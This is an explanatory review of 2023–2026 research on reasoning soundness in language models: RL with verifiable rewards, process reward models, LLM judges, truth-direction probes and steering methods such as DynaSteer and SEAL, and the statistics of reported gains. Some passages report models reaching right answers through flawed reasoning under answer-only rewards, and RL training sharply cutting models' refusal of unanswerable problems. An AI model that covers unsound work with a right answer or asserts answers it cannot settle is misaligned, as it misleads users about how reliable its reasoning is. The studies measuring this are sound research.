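In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of training usually improves a model's reasoning, even though it doesn't score the steps and so could encourage lucky guesses. They consider a common method in which the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the ones below it less likely.

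Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta.$$

A sound attempt beats this average by (1 − p)(α − β), and an unsound one falls short of it by p(α − β). The method divides both differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which does not change their signs, so training favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is larger than β. For example, with p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the average reward is 0.6, and sound attempts beat it by 0.3.

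However, the 30% of unsound attempts that happen to reach the right answer receive the same reward as the sound ones. Training also favours sound reasoning less when a problem is easy enough to solve with a poor argument, because β is then close to α. Once every attempt in a group is right, the rewards are all equal and provide no training signal.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and had another model judge the reasoning traces. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from the start of training. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting nearly all the easier training problems right, many of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning.

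Wen and colleagues also compared a trained model with its base model on new problems. Earlier researchers had noticed that a base model often catches up with its trained version when both get many attempts, and had concluded that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues also found that the base model caught up when they counted only right answers. When they required sound reasoning as well, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, whose problems the base model could already solve within a few tries. Those problems may have been easy for it or included in its training data. Either way, these commonly used benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this kind of improvement.

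Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report the opposite trend. They used reinforcement learning to train several models, including DeepSeek and Phi-4 models, on grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and multiple-choice questions about code. They examined the answers and traces every 50 training steps. Answer accuracy rose while the share of correct traces fell. The paper shows this only in a graph, so the size of the fall is hard to judge.

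The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues counted a trace as correct only if it contained no false statement and skipped no step. They also found that traces grew longer early in training and then shortened, so a model could lose marks just for leaving out steps it no longer needed to write. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to be right for a bad reason, and by Wen and colleagues' argument, improvement should be smallest in that case.

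A third study suggests a middle position. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K. Among the problems that the model solved only after training, about 85% had a trace in which GPT-4o found no error. They interpret this as better local coherence but warn that it does not show that the whole argument is valid. The evidence is weak even for coherence, because GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set where half of the responses had no error.

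One remedy is to reward the reasoning directly. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each training problem, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these schemes. When they used the scores as the reward instead of answer correctness, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer became more common, probably because the model wrote out more of its working. Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and judged the final results, which could favour the new method, but a manual check found no sign of this bias. The experiments covered only mathematics.

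### Three ways to label a step

Training a model to judge reasoning requires examples of good and bad steps. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels, known as PRM800K, by having people mark each step of a solution as good, bad or neutral and stop at the first mistake. They then trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole solution, so one bad step can lower the score sharply. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

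Lightman and colleagues used this model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem and reached 78.2% on MATH-500. Using a similar model trained only on final answers gave 72.4%, and choosing the most common answer gave 69.6%. Labelling steps clearly helped, but the comparison graded solutions by their final answers, so it does not show how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning.

A cheaper method, which *Math-Shepherd* (2024) popularised for mathematics, needs no human labels. Starting from a partial solution, a model writes several continuations, and the latest step gets a good label if they reach the right answer often enough, or in one version if any of them does. The label measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there, not whether the step is true. In the logarithm solution, the false claim about k between 4 and 8 was followed by the right answer,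 so a continuation like the printed one would count in favour of the false step. Requiring all ten continuations to agree, as Wang and colleagues did for their steering vectors, removes much of the noise, but the labels still depend entirely on final answers.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test how well models find errors. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a model cannot score well by approving every solution. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained with Math-Shepherd's labels scored 31.5%, while one of the same size trained on PRM800K scored 56.5%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports 73.5% for another model of that size. Its developers trained it only on examples for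 which sampled continuations and a language-model judge agreed on the error's location.

The third method is to use a language model as the judge. Most recent studies rely on it because it is quick and needs no special training, but its reliability varies widely. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. On the solutions that Guo and colleagues collected, QwQ-32B scored 52.9%, o1 74.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.3%.

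These scores are less impressive than they look, because 88 of the 146 solutions to problems with a final answer were unsound, and a judge that rejected all 146 would score 75% on that part of the set. Better instructions helped the weaker judges. QwQ-32B's score rose to 74.3% when Guo and colleagues gave it a list of common errors and made it check one step at a time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the list alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

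Faulty reasoning is especially hard for process reward models to detect when the final answer is right. In a test by Mang and colleagues, an open 7-billion-parameter process reward model had an F1 score of only 0.38 on this task. Their own model, which could consult a marking scheme, scored 0.69, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90.

Even a judge of that quality can give a misleading estimate when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 right answers have faulty reasoning, a judge that catches 90% of the faulty solutions but also flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 9 of each. It will report a rate of 18% when the true rate is 10%. An intervention that made solutions tidier but no sounder could reduce the false alarms and appear to improve the reasoning. A study that reports step validity should therefore have people grade a sample of solutions from both before and after the intervention.

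### Judges trained on mathematics and used on code

A judge that learns from mathematics what a good argument looks like might also recognise a good program. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B. They trained one copy on mathematical problems and another on programming problems. In training, the model saw a problem with 2 to 16 candidate solutions, at most half of them correct, and was rewarded for picking a correct one. Each copy then chose among eight solutions to each problem from three mathematics contests (two years of the AIME, and the Harvard-MIT tournament, HMMT) and from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

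| Judge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.75 | 38.33 | 26.67 | 34.72 |
| Trained on mathematics | 65.00 | 54.17 | 36.25 | 36.45 |
| Trained on code | 57.08 | 44.58 | 26.25 | 36.84 |
| Perfect judge | 70.00 | 60.00 | 53.33 | 45.59 |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with code more than training on code helps with mathematics, but the table shows the reverse in percentage points. The judge trained on mathematics gained 1.7 points on code, while the judge trained on code gained 8.3 on AIME 2024 and 6.3 on AIME 2025, but lost 0.4 on HMMT.

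The conclusion holds only when gains are measured relative to those from training in the same domain. Training on code added only 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench, and training on mathematics added 1.7, about four fifths as much. On the three contests, training on code produced about a third of the gain from training on mathematics. Relative and absolute comparisons are both legitimate, but someone who wants better code will care more about the 1.7 points. The benefit was even smaller when the stronger Qwen3-8B wrote the candidate programs. The judge trained on mathematics then chose a correct program for 56.3% of the problems, against 55.8% for a single attempt with no judge.

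Other work also finds that judges trained on mathematics can be used on code. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that process reward models trained on mathematics chose programs about as well as those trained on code. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced ThinkPRM, a judge that writes out its checks before giving a verdict. They trained it on about 1% of the labels in PRM800K, and on part of LiveCodeBench it still beat a conventional process reward model trained on all of them by 4.5 percentage points. Both judges learned from mathematics, so the result is evidence that writing out the checks helps, but it provides little evidence about how much worse a judge does without training on code.

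Another possible reason the two kinds of judge perform equally well is that training on code works badly. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest this when they attribute their small gains on code to unreliable unit tests and to the range of things a judge of programs has to consider. All three studies count a choice as good if the program passes its tests, so none of them shows that a judge trained on mathematics can find a faulty step in reasoning about code.

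Research on such steps has begun only recently. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,376 traces from two DeepSeek-R1 models on four kinds of programming task. Three language models judged each trace, and people settled the uncertain cases. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the traces were invalid, including 15% of those from the full-sized model and 40% of those from a version with 8 billion parameters. These rates are not comparable with the ones for mathematics, because they include traces that led to wrong answers. Yin and colleagues also asked whether a trace was consistent and made coherent progress, so a long detour could count against it even if every statement was true.

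### Problems that have no answer

MATH has no problems that leave out a fact needed to solve them. Removing such a fact from a problem is one way to test whether a model is honest about what it can't work out. If the question about Tom's marbles didn't give the number of yellow ones, the answer would be 6 with one yellow marble and 7 with two or more, so the model should say that the question can't be settled.

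Training on right answers seems to make models worse at declining questions they should not answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, altered mathematical problems to make them unanswerable and found that standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate by more than 80%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that are underspecified or rest on a false premise. Models tuned for reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining than comparable models without that tuning, even in mathematics and science.

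In the AbstentionBench tests, a carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. Song, Shi and Zhao had more success by changing the training data. When 10% of it consisted of unanswerable problems, models regained much of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to factual questions outside mathematics.

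## Finding and using a direction for correct reasoning inside a model

Checking a reasoning trace takes a person or a second model. Examining the model's internal state while it works might take fewer resources. If that state differs between solutions that are going well and solutions that are going badly, a simple calculation could detect the difference. Researchers could then try to push the state towards the one found in solutions that are going well, which is the idea behind steering along a "truth" direction.

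### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds a value to each number. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 numbers, and researchers treat it as a vector h in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens and each produce a shorter vector.

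A linear probe is a simple classifier for these vectors. A researcher collects activations from two kinds of example, such as true and false statements, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one kind and negative for the other. The probe is kept simple because a complicated classifier might compute the answer itself. A linear probe can succeed only if a single direction in the activations already separates the two kinds, though the model may not use that information.

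Steering tests this by changing the activations and seeing what the model does. The most common method averages the activations of each kind, giving μ⁺ for the desired examples and μ⁻ for the others. It then takes the mean-difference vector

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

and, while the model runs, replaces h with

$$h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the vector that steering adds. If μ⁺ is (5, 2) and μ⁻ is (2, −2), then v is (3, 4), which has length 5. With α = 2, steering adds (1.2, 1.6) to the activations.

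### Steering on true and false answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to factual questions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs through LLaMA-7B, recorded every attention head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% correctly.

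Next they steered the most promising heads while the model wrote its answers. Their main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The unsteered model scored 30.5%, and steering along the mean difference raised this to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%, so the choice of direction mattered. Steering along the probe's weights gave only 34.8%, even with the strength tuned separately for each direction, so the direction a classifier learns is not always the best one to steer along.

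When each method could use only 5% of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, lower than the 49.5% from putting example questions and answers in the prompt. Using both together scored 51.4%.

Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. They tried the same vectors on three other sets of questions and found gains of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, which suggests some generality, at least for factual questions. But they always probed the activations after a complete answer, which doesn't exist yet in the middle of a mathematical solution.

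### How DynaSteer builds its vectors

Wang and colleagues tried to find a signal at that earlier stage. Their method, DynaSteer, begins by having the model solve training problems from GSM8K and MATH and pausing it at sentences where it seems uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens split it equally. High entropy suggests a point where the solution could go in different ways.

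At each fork, the model writes ten random continuations. If all ten reach the right answer, the activations at the fork are labeled "truth", and if none does, they are labeled "fallacy". DynaSteer discards the mixed cases. Even when each continuation has a 90% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 35% of the time, so DynaSteer discards about 65% of such forks.

With these labels, Wang and colleagues trained a probe for each attention head. Accuracy levelled off near 55%, barely above chance, when they cut the text at arbitrary tokens, but exceeded 69% in several heads when they cut only at the ends of sentences. They then grouped nearby activations with k-means clustering and trained a separate probe for each group, which raised accuracy to about 78%. They conclude that the signal is found in complete sentences and varies with the kind of reasoning, such as planning a solution or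 recalling a fact.

Problem difficulty could also explain some of this accuracy. The model is more likely to succeed ten times out of ten on an easy problem and to fail all ten times on a hard one, so a probe could do well above chance by detecting which problems are easy for the model. Such a probe would help predict scores but would reveal little about whether the latest sentence was sound.

Detecting the signal more accurately also did not improve steering. A more flexible probe, which combines information across tokens, raised detection accuracy from 78% to 84%, but benchmark scores stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues expected this, because DynaSteer uses the probes only to choose which heads to steer and calculates the steering vectors separately.

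The method pairs "truth" and "fallacy" forks from the same context, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and clusters the differences. This pairing should reduce the influence of difficulty on the clusters. The method then calculates a separate steering vector for each cluster in each chosen head.

### Correcting for noise

DynaSteer does not use the plain mean difference for these vectors, because the mean difference does not correct for activations that vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the label. Wang and colleagues found that the mean difference pushed "truth" states 39% as strongly as "fallacy" states, so it risked disturbing solutions that were already going well.

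They replaced it with Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard statistical method for separating two groups:

$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies within the two groups and how the coordinates vary together. Writing δ for μ⁺ − μ⁻, the formula gives the direction w that maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w},$$

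the squared gap between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups.

An example in two dimensions shows what the correction does. Suppose the average "truth" state exceeds the average "fallacy" state by 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, so δ = (2, 1). The first coordinate is noisy, with a variance of 16 within each group, perhaps because it mostly reflects the length of the sentence. The second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then

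$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix}2/16\\ 1/1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.125\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean difference points mainly along the first coordinate, where the gap is larger, while Fisher's vector points almost entirely along the second, where the gap is smaller but much more reliable. The two vectors are about 56 degrees apart.

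Along the mean difference, the gap between the groups is 5 and the standard deviation is √65, a ratio of 0.62. Along Fisher's vector, the gap is 1.25 and the standard deviation is √1.25, a ratio of 1.12. If both groups are the same size and normally distributed, the best cut-off classifies 62% of states correctly along the mean difference and 71% along Fisher's vector.

Better separation does not guarantee better steering. In the example, a push along the mean difference can move the average "fallacy" state exactly onto the average "truth" state. A push along Fisher's vector cannot, because it hardly changes the first coordinate. Li and colleagues similarly found that probe weights, which are closely related to Fisher's vector, steered worse than the mean difference. (For normally distributed groups with the same covariance, the probe and Fisher's method estimate the same direction.) Wang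 and colleagues report the opposite, with higher benchmark scores for Fisher's vector. The studies used different models and tasks, and DynaSteer also varies the strength of its push, so neither result shows which vector is better in general.

### Steering while the model works

When DynaSteer runs, the model first writes each sentence without steering. If a sentence comes early in the solution and its average entropy is above a threshold, DynaSteer deletes it and has the model write it again with the vectors added. The threshold is the 80th percentile of entropy in the training data, so roughly one sentence in five should exceed it.

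The strength of the push depends on how far the current state falls short of a typical "truth" state. For each cluster, DynaSteer projects the state onto Fisher's vector and compares the result with the average projection m and standard deviation s of the "truth" examples:

$$\eta = \alpha\tanh\!\left(\max\!\left(0,\frac{m - v^\top h}{s}\right)\right).$$

A state at or beyond the average gets no push, and a state one standard deviation below it gets a push of 0.76α. The push never exceeds α. DynaSteer adds the pushes from all the clusters instead of first identifying which kind of reasoning is under way.

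The decision to act early, and only at uncertain sentences, comes from an experiment on failed solutions. Wang and colleagues restarted them at various points and counted a point as recoverable if at least one new continuation reached the right answer. Where entropy was low, at most 12.3% of the points were recoverable, compared with 58.3% where it was high. They also divided the solutions into five parts by position, and the recovery rate fell from 62.9% in the first part to 24.9% in the last.

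In the caption to these results, Wang and colleagues describe them as recovery "under representation editing", which would mean that steering was on. But the formula and the main text describe ordinary random sampling, and they call the result a measure of the model's intrinsic ability to correct itself. If there was no steering, the experiment shows where a second attempt is worth making, but not that the vector helps it succeed. DynaSteer steers the model while giving it a second attempt, so the fairest comparison would be with a version that rewrites the same sentences without any vector.

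The recovery rates also overstate the model's ability to correct itself, because one successful continuation is enough to count as a recovery. With ten continuations and the same chance at every point, a recovery rate of 58.3% would require each continuation to succeed only about 8% of the time. A continuation that starts early in a failed solution may also start before the first mistake, which makes it much like a new attempt at the problem.

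### What the label "truth" records

DynaSteer's label depends on what the model does after a sentence, so a sentence can be true and still count as a fallacy.

For example, one problem Wang and colleagues discuss asks for a number x between 0 and 180 for which the tangents of 53°, 81° and x° have the same product and sum. Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B starts by correctly writing that tan 53° ≈ 1.3270 and tan 81° ≈ 6.3138, but it ends up with about 45.8 instead of the correct answer, 46. Wang and colleagues found that solutions using this numerical approach consistently failed.

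The route itself is sound. Setting the product equal to the sum and solving for the unknown tangent gives

$$\tan x^\circ = \frac{1.3270 + 6.3138}{1.3270 \times 6.3138 - 1} \approx 1.0356,$$

so x is 46.0 to one decimal place. The model must have gone wrong later. With steering, it instead recalls that the product and the sum are equal when the three angles add up to 180°, and subtracts to get 46. Steering has moved the model from a valid method that it carries out badly to a valid method that it carries out well. This is a real improvement, but the sentence it replaced was true.

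A false sentence can also get the label "truth". This happens if a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 but corrects the error in all ten continuations and reaches the right answer. The label also depends on the model, since a stronger one might have finished the tangent calculation, which would have changed that sentence's label from "fallacy" to "truth".

In other examples, the label fits its ordinary meaning better. One problem defines a sequence in which each term is computed from the previous four. Without steering, Qwen3-8B makes an arithmetic error at the ninth term, writing 11 instead of −523, and everything after it is wrong. With steering, it correctly writes that each term is the negative of the one five places earlier, which leads straight to the answer. Sentences containing errors probably lead to failure more often than sentences without them, so the two meanings should overlap. But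 it would be more accurate to call the direction a predictor of this model's success on this kind of problem.

DynaSteer also discards the cases where steering could help most. It calculates its vectors only from forks where the outcome was the same all ten times, which excludes forks where the model could go either way. The vectors may still work on those forks, but this is an assumption about how activations vary between the two extremes.

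### One direction or several

If a single direction separated good reasoning from bad in every subject, a vector from mathematics should also help with code. Early results on factual statements were somewhat encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 experiments in which Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects and successfully applied them to another. However, when Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with negations added to the statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

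Azizian and colleagues then ran a broader test, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic word problems. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict from the final activations whether the answer was correct, then tested it on the other six. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but those trained on biology or arithmetic did not transfer to other datasets. Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

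They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the pair from the two most similar general-knowledge datasets scored above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

"Orthogonal" is too strong a word, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate that two probes have something in common. Attempts to build a general probe provide more convincing evidence. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the other six datasets' probes also did worse, even though its weights were chosen using data from the seventh. A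 shared signal may exist, but these probes made little use of it.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) offer less direct evidence in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. For 20 pairs of models, they fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from the other's. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Maps fitted and tested on the same kind of question reached about 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.40 on GSM8K. The average R² fell to −3.83 when they applied the TruthfulQA maps to GSM8K, and to −1.73 when they applied the GSM8K maps to TruthfulQA.

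Armstrong and colleagues conclude that factual and mathematical reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space, which would make a universal truth direction less likely. But their maps cover the activations as a whole, not only the difference between correct and incorrect answers. If word problems only shifted the average activation, the maps could fail badly even though that difference was the same for factual questions and word problems.

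DynaSteer needs several clusters even within mathematics, so it was designed without relying on a single direction. The best evidence that its vectors are useful outside mathematics is that they raise scores on code. Wang and colleagues also report large gains on questions that require combining several facts, but all four steering methods they tested raised Qwen3-8B's score on these questions by at least 9.7 percentage points. One of the four, Inference-Time Intervention, barely changed the same model's mathematics scores, so the gains on those questions may have little to do with a signal for correct reasoning.

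None of the probe studies included programming, so they do not rule out a direction common to mathematics and code. Even without a common direction, steering could improve a code score by changing a habit that wastes tokens in both domains, such as checking the same step repeatedly.

### Vectors that reduce rechecking

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to change this habit. They had reasoning models solve 1,000 training problems from MATH and split each trace into paragraphs. They classed paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "let me check" as reflection, those with "alternatively" or "another approach" as changes of method, and the rest as execution. They then subtracted the average activation for reflection and changes of method from the average for execution to get a vector. They did not consider whether a paragraph was true or led to the right answer. Adding the vector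 at paragraph breaks makes the model continue calculating.

They then used this vector, without any change, on 400 LiveCodeBench problems. The table shows the percentage solved by two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

| Model | Decoding | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B | Sampling | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| 7B | Greedy | 44.5 | 51.7 |
| 7B | Sampling | 49.7 | 56.3 |

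The smaller model's 10-point gain is the most striking result, but it depends on greedy decoding. Sampling without steering did slightly better than greedy decoding with steering. Chen and colleagues mention that steering keeps models from getting stuck in endless rechecking, and random sampling can also break such a loop. The larger model gained nearly the same amount under both kinds of decoding, which is better evidence that the vector itself helps.

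Chen and colleagues got much of the effect without a vector by making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less probable. Under sampling, this word penalty raised the 7B model's code score by 4.1 points, compared with 6.6 for steering. QwQ-32B gained 5.3 points from the penalty and 6.6 from steering. But the penalty lowered the 1.5B model's score by 1.4 points.

A vector taken from programming problems worked less well on code than the one from MATH. With greedy decoding, the smaller model scored 23.8% and the larger 49.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that MATH has a wider range of problems and difficulty levels, which produces a more general vector. The MATH vector's effect on code counts as transfer in the sense used here, but the vector seems to transfer a way of managing the work rather than mathematical skill.

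Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable the keywords are in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 541 places where a keyword had marked a reflection or change of method and had the 1.5B model continue from each one ten times. At 93.3% of them, the behaviour returned in fewer than eight of the ten continuations. They then built the vector from only the other 36 places and removed some information about the topic of each question, which raised the MATH-500 score from SEAL's 73.4% to 78.4%.

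Their results also show that SEAL helps more when the output limit is lower. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, SEAL raised the MATH-500 score from 18.2% to 42.6%, a gain of 24.4 points. With 4,096 tokens, it raised the score from 60.8% to 73.4%, a gain of 12.6 points. Much of the vector's benefit probably comes from helping the model finish within the limit. Zhuang and colleagues got about half of the gain at 4,096 tokens just by asking the model in the prompt to reflect less. They did not test code.

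### Vectors trained by reward, and vectors from judged steps

Researchers can also train a steering vector directly, by rewarding a model for right answers while changing only the vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this on mathematics and then investigated how the vectors worked. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector in the last layer produced more than half of the improvement from training the whole model. It mainly made the model more likely to start its response with the word "To".

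Sinii and colleagues checked this by adding "To" to the end of each prompt without steering the model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The opening word presumably leads the model to use a style of solution it already handles well. Vectors in earlier layers worked differently, so the result does not explain all steering. But it shows that most of the effect of a vector trained only on correct answers can come from the first word of the solution. Changing the prompt is an easy way to test for this.

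*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding a direction for sound reasoning. Like DynaSteer, it looks for uncertain points in mathematical solutions, using 200 problems. At each point the model proposes 32 possible next steps, and GPT-5.6 judges each step on its own merits. A step is labelled positive if it is valid, apart from minor flaws, and makes substantial progress, and negative if it is invalid, harmful or clearly unproductive. The label doesn't depend on the final answer, so a step with the correct tangent values would not be labelled negative just because the model later went wrong.

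The vectors come from comparing positive and negative steps that follow the same text, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce them, though such differences might affect DynaSteer's probes. The vectors still mix soundness with usefulness, because a true but repetitive step counts as negative. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of GPT-5.6's labels along with its explanations, and both accepted 86.5% of the labels. Seeing the explanations may have made the students more likely to agree.

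While the model runs, the method finds the group of training states nearest to the current one and picks a vector from that group at random. Zhang and colleagues tested this matching by shuffling the groups, which lowered performance across nine benchmarks more than removing any other component did. This is more evidence against a single direction that works everywhere.

On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, steering raised the scores of four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points. The smallest model's score rose from 35.4% to 37.9%. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, so unfinished answers are less likely to explain the gain than in the tests with short limits. Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that only encourage the model to explore more varied solutions, without a steering vector, for example by sampling more randomly at uncertain tokens. Compared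 with the best of these methods for each model, the vectors added only 0.8 to 1.1 points, or about two or three problems.

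## Whether the reported steering gains exceed chance

An advantage of two or three problems out of 279 could easily be luck. Most of the gains reported for DynaSteer are larger. Wang and colleagues tested it on three models and reported a single score for each model and benchmark, with no error bars or repeated runs. The scores are given to two decimal places, which is enough to work out how many problems each model solved.

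### From percentages to problems

HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so a score of 65.24% means the model solved 107 of them. The table converts the other scores in the same way, using 500 problems for MATH-500, 40 for AMC23 and 378 for MBPP+.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | Net gain | Most losses for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 346 | 374 | 28 | 81 |
| | AMC23 | 16 | 19 | 3 | – |
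| | HumanEval+ | 107 | 111 | 4 | – |
| | MBPP+ | 190 | 206 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 239 | 262 | 23 | 51 |
| | AMC23 | 11 | 14 | 3 | – |
| | HumanEval+ | 78 | 89 | 11 | 7 |
| | MBPP+ | 191 | 206 | 15 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 420 | 431 | 11 | 7 |
| | AMC23 | 26 | 29 | 3 | – |
| | HumanEval+ | 131 | 134 | 3 | – |
| | MBPP+ | 234 | 248 | 14 | 15 |

The last column comes from a significance test explained below. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, the three models gained 43, 16 and 25.

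Qwen3-1.7B's gain is larger in percentage points on AMC23 (7.5) than on MATH-500 (5.6), but it amounts to three problems on AMC23, compared with 28 on MATH-500.

### How much of a gain could be luck

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. A model that solves a share p of the pool will score slightly above or below p on a sample of n tasks, and the typical size of this error is the standard error:

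$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The unsteered Qwen3-1.7B solves 65.2% of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Steering raised the score by 2.4 points, less than one standard error. The standard error is about 2.6 points on MBPP+, 2.1 on MATH-500 and 7.7 on AMC23.

Comparing a gain with these figures is too strict, because both versions of the model attempted the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to be easy raises both scores, and the luck largely cancels out. A paired test allows for this by looking only at tasks whose result changed. Call a task a win if only the steered model solved it, and a loss if only the unsteered model did. If steering made no difference, each changed task would be as likely to be a win as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With b wins and a smaller number c of losses, the probability of a result at least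 this lopsided in either direction is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

Researchers usually call a result significant if this p-value is below 0.05. The lowest possible p-value for Qwen3-1.7B's net gain of four on HumanEval+ is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, from four wins and no losses. Even with no losses, a model needs six wins to get below 0.05, so the gains marked with a dash in the table cannot be significant on their own. These include all three gains on AMC23 and two of the three on HumanEval+.

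The same model's net gain of 16 on MBPP+ could be very strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on the wins and losses behind it. With 16 wins and no losses, the p-value is about 0.00003. With 37 wins and 21 losses it is 0.048, just under the 0.05 threshold, and with 38 and 22 it is 0.052. The last column of the table gives this limit for each comparison. Wang and colleagues don't report the wins and losses, but anyone with the two sets of outputs could count them in a few minutes.

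Indirect evidence suggests that there were few losses on code. DynaSteer deletes and rewrites uncertain sentences, which added an average of only 13 tokens per task for Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP+, so most solutions probably had at most one sentence rewritten. If the model otherwise used greedy decoding, any program without a rewritten sentence was unchanged and could not become a loss. On MATH-500, rewriting added about 107 tokens per problem, so more results could change in either direction. Qwen3-8B's gain there is significant only if it lost seven problems or fewer.

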